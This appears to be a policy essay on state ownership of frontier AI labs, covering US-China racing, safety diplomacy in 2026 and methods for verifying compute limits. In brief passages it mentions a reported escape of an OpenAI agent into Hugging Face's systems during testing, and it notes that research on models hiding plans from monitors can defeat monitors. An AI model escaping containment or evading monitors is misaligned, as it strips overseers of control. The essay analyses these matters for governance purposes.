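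David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of public stakes, was the main person to connect them with the race. He warned that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control, as Lichtenberg reported. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang doubted that the two governments were copying each other. She argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026) that the state stakes look like convergence but belong to very different strategies.

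Coincidence explains the purchases and proposals better than reaction does, although the two governments clearly did react to each other over capital and technology. Private worries about the rival may still have played a part, since governments seldom publish their reasons in security matters. The episode is also a weak test of nationalization, because the equity stakes were tiny or hypothetical. A Chinese takeover of DeepSeek would have alarmed Washington far more than a 0.28% holding.

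### How hard private labs already race

State ownership can speed up the race only if private owners are holding back. In the two-team example, teams with an enmity of 0.8 both cut corners already, so raising it to 1 would change nothing. In the Armstrong model, teams can always cut a little more, so raising enmity would still add some danger.

Public shareholding is, for now, a small part of the money behind the race, and private labs are not short of funds. The AI fund paid about $150 million for its DeepSeek shares, while OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was worth $122 billion, roughly 800 times as much. The fund's entire capital is less than a tenth of that round. China's larger venture fund could add a good deal more, but it has to cover many technologies.

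The labs' leaders also admit to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Some critics said a slowdown would protect the leading companies from new competitors. None of the leaders seemed willing to slow down much alone.

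At the end of that month, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord initiated by the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

A government owner would make the most difference if the labs became willing to slow down together. A government with a majority stake in each lab could make the slowdown binding or forbid it. According to the Cairo Review, the June 2026 executive order on early access to new models insisted on "global AI dominance". A majority owner with that aim might tell labs that wanted to pause to keep going.

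## Whether governments that own labs can cooperate on safety

The United States and China reached several understandings about AI safety in 2026, when the American government owned no part of the American frontier labs and the Chinese state held only minority stakes in some Chinese ones. The talks are therefore a good measure of how much two governments can agree on without owning the labs they are discussing.

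### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Shortly before Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed at the summit that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials had met once before, in Geneva in 2024. Both sides called that meeting constructive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but they never held a second round under President Biden.

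The new talks took place in September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit, after which a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

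China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement and added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

On 16 November, the day Trump left for another meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that used American chips the companies could not buy. Under the new rule, which took effect immediately, data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must identify the end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

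The two leaders met three days later. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention the chip rule, military AI or guardrails. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report by the news aggregator BigGo Finance that does not include the text of any guardrails. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

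The promise about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes two versions. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much narrower. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break only the first promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

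| Measure | Who announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments | Political promise |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Political promise, with no public definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | China's foreign ministry | Unsigned when announced in September |
| Human control of AI | Xi, in Xinhua's report | Statement of aims |
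| Human role in military decisions | Bessent | Verbal account, missing from Xinhua's report |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report | No published text |
| Chip rule of 16 November | United States alone | Binding law, in force |

The United States imposed the only binding measure in the table unilaterally. Biden and Xi had made slightly more progress in November 2024, when both governments published a statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

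Still, Beijing did not cancel the meeting in response to the chip rule, and both sides kept the safety talks separate from the chip dispute. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

### What labs, institutes and scientists exchange now

Private labs in the same country already cooperate on safety to some extent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. In late 2024 the American and British governments' safety institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release. The two institutes belong to an international network that includes Japan, Singapore and several European countries, but not China.

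Most of the exchange across the Pacific is between scientists. Since 2023, leading Western and Chinese researchers have met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements. These meetings require little of governments, and participants can discuss subjects that officials avoid. A China-US Focus commentary on the first official talks predicted that the most productive discussions of military AI would remain outside government. It also doubted the value of a hotline, since earlier ones had worked badly. In 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

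Chinese scholars quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China have modest hopes for the official talks. One calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggests narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises in which officials rehearse responding to an AI emergency.

There is little public sign that American and Chinese labs exchange safety results directly, even though most of them are private. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, without a government order. If private American and Chinese labs barely cooperate now, state ownership would disrupt less cooperation between them than among the American labs.

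### How ownership could get in the way

Much safety research is also useful to an attacker. A lab that works out how a model can hide its plans from a monitor has found a danger worth reporting to everyone and a way to defeat a rival's monitors. A private lab might publish the finding to attract researchers or reassure customers. A government that owned the lab would be more likely to ask first whether publishing it would help a rival's armed forces.

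Belfield contrasts AI companies with secure government sites, where staff may need to be citizens, disclose their finances and drug habits, and get permission to attend a scientific conference abroad. Many work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones. He thinks such rules would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work. He also blames secrecy for some Cold War panics, such as the "missile gap", when American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

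Secrecy does not depend on ownership, however. Belfield expects labs to adopt the strictest security only if a government makes them, and a government could require it of private labs too. State laboratories can also cooperate when their governments want them to. In the 1990s American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, all owned by their governments, worked together to protect Russian plutonium and uranium from theft. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and Russia badly needed the money that came with the work.

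Researchers who become government employees can also lose the freedom to work with foreign colleagues. Since 2011, a clause that Congress put in a spending bill has barred NASA, the American space agency, from working directly with China without special clearance. An astronomer at a private university can collaborate with Chinese colleagues on her own account, but a NASA scientist cannot without that clearance. Congress could as easily attach the same clause to the budget of a national AI lab, and doing so would probably be popular.

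State ownership would also make it easier to mistake an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an agent from a lab owned by the US government broke into a server in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was a failed test or an attack. One of the scholars in AI Safety in China already worries that a government might misread a malfunction as an attack.

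State ownership could also reduce the number of incidents the new channel handles. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to shared problems, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, and handling clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. That division is fairly easy to apply while most labs are private. If the two states owned the labs, officials might argue about whether an incident was a shared problem or a hostile act before they discussed the incident itself.

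Safety rules can already look like trade weapons. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been right, but few people in Beijing would have taken them as neutral advice. In the interview about military decisions, Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If Washington owned shares in OpenAI, it would have a direct financial interest in other countries rejecting Chinese models as unsafe.

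Trump gave an example of the opposite problem, in which a government holds back on security measures to protect a relationship with another country. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Officials who negotiate trade and safety together can give up one to gain the other, whether or not their government owns shares in a lab.

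Shares would also give negotiators a financial motive to protect the labs' value, which critics of public stakes fear in regulators. Suppose the government owned 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a joint slowdown with China cut the companies' value by a fifth. At OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's listing price, the government would lose about $24 billion on paper. With half of each company, it would lose about $235 billion. A $24 billion loss is small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year, but a president would notice a $235 billion loss.

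Under Bernie Sanders's bill, the Treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, would also head the department that receives half the labs' shares, though an independent commission would vote them. But American officials already want their labs to stay ahead for military reasons. That motive is probably much stronger than any desire for dividends, and selling the shares would not remove it.

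### What an owner could promise

The best argument for ownership is that a government can make promises on behalf of a lab it controls. American officials can currently tell Beijing about an accident only if they hear of it, and the classified testing that began under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. American officials also disagree about who is in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists nine American bodies with some part in frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting the diplomacy. Responsibility in China is similarly spread across ministries and agencies. In both countries, the people with the skills to test a model tend not to be the people with authority.

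A state-owned lab would put skilled testers and a chain of command in the same organization, but a government can get most of the same benefit by passing a law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to report critical safety incidents to state officials. A federal version would give Washington information to share with other governments without requiring it to own shares in any lab. Ownership would help most where no rule exists yet, because an owner could order a lab to share a finding that legislators hadn't foreseen.

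State ownership would also reduce the number of parties that have to agree. Suppose six private labs sign a safety pledge and each has a 90% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep it is about 53%. Two governments would do as well if each had about a 73% chance of keeping the pledge. It is hard to say whether they would. A government has more reason to cheat than a company does, since it is thinking about war, but it also has more to lose from being caught, because the other side can retaliate over trade or Taiwan.

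Ownership might also make leaders feel responsible for accidents, since they could not blame a private company. But under the usual rules of international law, ownership alone does not make a state responsible for what a company does. The state is responsible if the company exercises government authority or acts on the state's instructions, as a national AI project probably would.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a discouraging example of how a government handles an accident at a facility it owns. The Soviet state told other countries nothing for more than two days, until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Its leaders kept quiet partly because the state was responsible for the accident. But in August Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly full account in Vienna, though they blamed the operators more than the reactor's design. By the end of September governments had negotiated a treaty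 that requires countries to report such accidents promptly.

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, the companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power stations formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members inspect one another's plants and share confidential reports of faults. They include American private utilities and state-owned operators in Russia, China and France, and these differences in ownership have not stopped them from cooperating. However, the association deals only with power stations, and its members do not compete to build the most powerful reactor. An AI lab's most capable model would have both civilian and military uses, so safety cooperation between labs would be harder to separate from military matters.

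### A lab owned by both rivals

If the danger comes from each government owning its own lab, the United States and China might own one together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that disarmament is less attractive for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could share its model with its rival. But a promise to share would not be credible, since either side could keep a better model hidden. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to depend on the same lab.

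Goldstein and Salib's plan would merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new lab, which would hire the world's best researchers and amass the largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The governments would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model would still be at a great disadvantage. Goldstein and Salib see leaks between the two groups of researchers as a benefit.

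They say much less about who would be in charge. Both states would pay, but there is no proposal for a board or a way to settle disputes. The rules would matter a good deal, because a dispute would stop the lab if large training runs needed both governments' consent, but keep it running if a halt needed both to agree.

The plan's weak point is that the joint lab must remain the best in the world. Unlike the international authority proposed for atomic energy in 1946, it would have no monopoly. Either government could take its copy of the base model, secretly add its own data and computing power, and pull ahead cheaply. The lab was supposed to solve this same credibility problem. It would also have to outpace private competitors such as Google, so it could not slow down for safety without losing the lead the plan depends on.

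The equal split of computing power would meet political resistance sooner, since Washington would have to give China chips that it now forbids China even to rent. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft.

### A lab owned by allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the main companies. He compares this allied project with private labs and a purely national project on seven qualities. He ranks the national project first for security, ahead of private labs for safety, and last for avoiding hostility with other countries. The allied project ranks first on five qualities, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. These are one scholar's judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate.

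His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid different amounts for different levels of access. The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of chips.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model.
3. If that works, they invest more with each generation.
4. Private and national labs join, because the partnership gets the first or only claim on the newest chips.
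5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries.

The United States would make the decisions. Belfield thinks voting among the members would risk deadlock, so the United States would consult allies, who could leave if they objected. The computers would be in the United States, under American security.

China would not be invited to join even in the last phase, but the partnership would become the main place for monitoring under an arms-control agreement. Belfield thinks a partnership of several governments would reassure Beijing more than one government acting alone. A president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if allies had to be told about each large training run. Risk assessments and other paperwork produced for the allies could also go to China in edited form.

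The order of these phases is the main problem. The partnership would gather the West's chips, money and researchers and widen its lead before offering reassurance. Moscow objected to a similar order in the Baruch plan. Belfield admits that adversaries could feel threatened, but a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have several years to act before the fifth phase. Offering China some monitoring during the pilot, when it would be easiest to try, would reduce this risk.

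### What smaller states could gain or lose

Belfield's proposal depends on countries that have no leading lab of their own. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories make the chips, and Britain and Canada have many skilled researchers. These countries could in theory withhold their contributions or start a project without the United States. Belfield considers that a distant second best, because the Asian allies rely on American protection. Britain and Canada have a reason to get any bargain in writing. They gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

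Countries without such assets would have less to bargain with. Today a government that dislikes one lab's terms can buy from another or download an open model. If two governments owned the leading labs, that government would have to choose between those two. Sovereign funds in Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore might be bought out or become junior partners of a foreign state. The rivalry already disadvantages smaller countries. The November chip rule requires additional licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips might be diverted from there.

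Other countries could also gain from this competition, as Costa Rica did when Beijing and Taipei competed for its recognition. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is already courting other countries with open-source AI, and two governments that own labs might offer cheap access to their models in return for political support. The price could rise later, since a government that gives its model away to gain influence can stop once it has enough.

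A formal bargain would be safer for smaller states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Smaller states could ask the two governments that own labs for something similar, such as guaranteed access to AI for medicine and science in exchange for letting inspectors into their data centres. This would be easier to negotiate with two governments than with a dozen companies, provided the two governments were talking to each other.

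## Whether state ownership would make an agreement easier to verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a chip). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Each government would want proof that the other's labs were complying, and a state owner could order its lab to provide that proof.

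*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND, divides verification into four questions: whether the lab did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so the agreement is only as strong as its weakest check.

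The lower the limit, the smaller the hidden sites inspectors would need to find. The table shows how long a training run of each size would take. Computing capacity is given in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, assuming each does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its maximum.

| Chips | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 231 days | 6 years | 63 years |
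| 10,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 231 days |

Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a hidden site with 1,000 chips hardly matters, while one with 10,000 could break the agreement in less than a year. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs, so governments would probably have to lower the limit over time, and smaller sites would then become a problem.

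### Which methods are ready

Most of the equipment ratings in the next table come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The ratings for network monitoring, staff and intelligence follow Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
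| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Ready |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has | Ready |
| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Ready for rough estimates |
| Network monitoring | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Needs research |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared training took place | Needs research |
| Features built into chips | What each chip computed | Needs research, then new chips |
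| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
| Intelligence | Breaches of any kind | Ready, but of unknown reliability |

Methods for inspecting the computation itself are the least mature. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious work. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the features built into chips, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

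*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China build trust in the years before a treaty. They would first open secure channels and exchange information, then test limits and verification between themselves, and finally turn the results into a treaty that other countries could join. A state that owned its labs could begin the exchange sooner because it would not have to persuade them to take part.

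### Chips and hidden sites

Counting chips is feasible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that print them. A registry would record each chip at the factory and track it until its owner destroyed it. Software could check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded question, which the chip would answer using a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in Beijing. A chip with no internet connection would not answer, so an inspector would have to check it in person.

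Registering the chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough and very high upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. These results assume that nobody tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and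 Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if someone tried to hide it.

Owning a lab would help a government very little in verifying an agreement. The useful records belong to chipmakers, dealers, builders and power companies, and a shareholder in OpenAI has no right to see them. Labs often don't own even the declared data centres. Anthropic depends on its suppliers' data centres, so a government that bought Anthropic would still have to get inspectors into buildings owned by companies such as Amazon and Google.

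State ownership could make a hidden site harder to find, as it helped the Soviet Union hide Biopreparat's work. A private company would need a power contract and a building permit, while a government could build on a military base and swear the contractors to secrecy. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists covert state projects first among three threats that verification must address. The other two are established labs, which he expects to be mostly law-abiding, and rogue academics.

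### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site would first count the chips and compare them with the registry. They could also check the building's plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting sites whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. Developers are getting better at spreading one run across many small sites, which weakens this rule.

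State ownership would help most with getting inspectors into the site. A government that owned the data centre as well as the lab could let them in the same day, while a private owner might ask for a warrant, as an American chemical company can. But a state lab would be more likely to share buildings and networks with the armed forces. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, because inspecting a military computer risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. If the government used managed access to protect those secrets, inspectors would see less of the site.

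Next, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. They could get a rough idea from power meters, because a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. They would estimate how much work the site could have done with the power it used, subtract the work the lab had declared, and ask about any large remainder. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% margin of error could hide the work of 10,000 chips. According to the first table, that many chips could break a limit of 10^26 in 231 days.

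*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device on the cable would convert all the traffic into short, timestamped codes without storing the traffic itself. The lab would later have to show that its declared work could account for the codes. If a finished model left the site by cable, its codes would match nothing the lab had declared, though someone might still carry the model out on a disk. So far the device is a design that nobody has deployed.

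Re-running samples would test the declaration itself:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that the training adjusts, together with a record of the data used.
2. Inspectors pick a few stretches between saved copies at random.
3. They repeat those stretches on computers they trust and check that they end up with nearly the same weights.

If the lab had falsified 1% of the stretches of training, inspectors who repeated 300 of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Forgery is still an unsolved problem, because a lab might construct a record that passes the test without having done the training. Repeating the work would also require the lab to hand over its most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose running the test in a data centre that both governments have checked and that releases only the result.

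A state owner could order its lab to save the copies, install the meters and hand over the records, but it could also order everyone involved to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues point out that most computer security assumes somebody in the chain is honest, whereas verification has to work even if the chip designer, the data centre and the lab are all colluding at a government's direction. When the lab, the data centre and the power company have different private owners, a foreign inspector can compare the lab's training records with the data centre's logs and the power company's bills. A government that owned all three could make the figures agree. It could also press private companies to falsify their records, but more people would have to cooperate, and some of the companies could lose customers abroad if the truth came out.

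Features built into the chips could give the most detailed evidence, such as a signed record of each computation. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security of similar features, and replacing four million vulnerable H100s, for example, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Beijing would also have to trust features designed in the United States, which will not be easier if Washington owns shares in American chipmakers, as it does in Intel.

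### Staff and spies

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology, and a large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each of them had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. If each had a 0.1% chance, that would fall to 25%.

Governments can raise the odds that lab staff will report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a lab regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the foreign inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee could check the parts of the lab's declaration that related to their own job. Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission,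 which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

State ownership would weaken most of these measures. Besides threatening informants with prison, a government could restrict the secret work to a small, vetted group. The rewards would no longer make sense either, since a state that fined its own lab would be paying informants with its own money. Money from the other government would look like payment for spying. An agreement could still require a state lab to send its staff to the inspectors, but the state would decide which of them knew about the secret work.

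*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project have stronger whistleblower protections and an internal audit team. Staff could also raise safety concerns anonymously by having someone else argue their case. These are sensible protections against accidents, but the reports would go to the project's board, its auditors and the executive branch, so a foreign government would hear only what they chose to share.

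In either case, there will probably be fewer human witnesses as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with a breach and to report it. Someone would have to remove that behaviour before cheating, and that person could become a witness.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches of an agreement without the other side's cooperation, and a private lab is usually the easier target. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone states. Such weak security is a serious danger because a thief could steal a powerful model, but it also gives a foreign government a fair chance of discovering a secret training run. A national project would have much better security, so its rivals would know less about what it was doing. Cold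 War arms treaties dealt with this problem by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring, and an AI agreement could include the same rule.

### Who is to blame for a breach

A private lab might break the limit without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report any breach they find on their own territory. A government that stayed silent about a breach would look complicit. Reporting it would show good faith, and the agreement could survive because the two governments would be on the same side against the lab.

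A state that owned a lab would have to report its own violations, and it would be tempted to keep quiet, as the Soviet government was after Chernobyl. Governments might also cover up for private labs if they valued the labs' lead enough, so state ownership seems likely to strengthen an existing motive for concealment.

### What a shareholder could tell outsiders

A government with a small stake would face less of this conflict, but its shares would give it little evidence. China's AI fund can read DeepSeek's financial reports and board resolutions, which might show a very large purchase of chips. They would be unlikely to reveal a forbidden training run, because one run costs little compared with a leading lab's total spending. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million, roughly a quarter of 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue as of May 2026. Baker and colleagues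 treat financial audits only as a supplement to other methods, because companies can forge documents.

The fund would also pass anything it learned to Beijing, which can already demand that information. Washington would have no more reason to believe the fund than to believe the Chinese foreign ministry.

A foreign shareholder is more independent. Suppose that Abu Dhabi's MGX still had private access to an American lab's accounts and found payments for an undeclared data centre. This information would be useful to Beijing, but labs normally require investors to keep such information secret, and MGX would risk its profits and the UAE's supply of American chips by helping China. MGX might also keep quiet because a scandal would reduce the value of its shares.

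The most useful evidence for verifying an agreement is technical, such as a list of planned training runs, but access to it can bring a foreign investor under CFIUS review. Passive foreign shareholders therefore get only the least useful information. The two governments could agree to an exception, such as letting each appoint an observer to the boards of the other's labs. The observers would need a contract or treaty allowing them to report breaches, and a government with that right would not need shares. Inspectors who look only for breaches would be better, because board observers would also hear every other secret the board discussed.

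### A law that admits inspectors

A government can also require private labs to allow inspections, but existing AI laws require much less. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on the companies' own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check them. The American scheme for early access to new models, which The Cairo Review calls "state access without formal state control", is voluntary and confidential, so a foreign government learns nothing from it.

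Belfield describes how a stronger law might develop. Labs would first have to notify the government before large training runs. Data centres would then report how they used their chips, and an auditor could check the reports by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, which might answer late if they were busy with an undeclared run. Inspections would come next, and an international agency would check that each country was enforcing its own rules. Countries would have a reason to accept the agency because those that refused would lose access to advanced chips.

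Foreign governments would still worry that national inspectors might go easy on their own country's companies. Scher suggests international search warrants, issued by a judge the host country has agreed to. He also suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organizations, like the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, who have worked at privately owned plants since 1978.

A law has a large advantage over buying the labs because it can cover everyone who owns chips. A government could nationalize six labs and still have no power to inspect a small cloud company with 10,000 chips. A law would also leave the labs' auditors, suppliers and public shareholders in place. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed how much it had promised to spend on computing, and a nationalized Anthropic would probably stop publishing such documents.

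The main disadvantage is time, because Congress would have to pass the law and companies might then challenge it. A judge might also limit what inspectors could see. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal and commercial obstacles, but they warn that these could stop verification before the technical limits do.

State ownership would help most in an emergency. If a serious accident led both governments to agree to stop all large training for a month, a government that owned its labs could order them to switch off the machines they ran and let foreign inspectors read the power meters the next day. A halt is also much easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors only need to confirm that the chips are off. To verify a limit that lasted years while labs continued ordinary work, inspectors would depend more on separate records and on staff who could speak up, so a law covering private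 companies looks better than state ownership.

State ownership would also matter more in the United States than in China. Beijing can already order its private labs to admit inspectors or to keep quiet, and the reported travel restrictions on two of Manus's leaders suggest that staff at private companies are not much freer than state employees. Nationalizing DeepSeek would therefore add little to the Chinese government's power to open the lab to inspectors, and Washington would lose few independent sources of information. Nationalizing OpenAI would give the American government considerably more authority over the company, but it would also deprive Beijing of much of the evidence it now gets from company filings, lawsuits, journalists and former employees.
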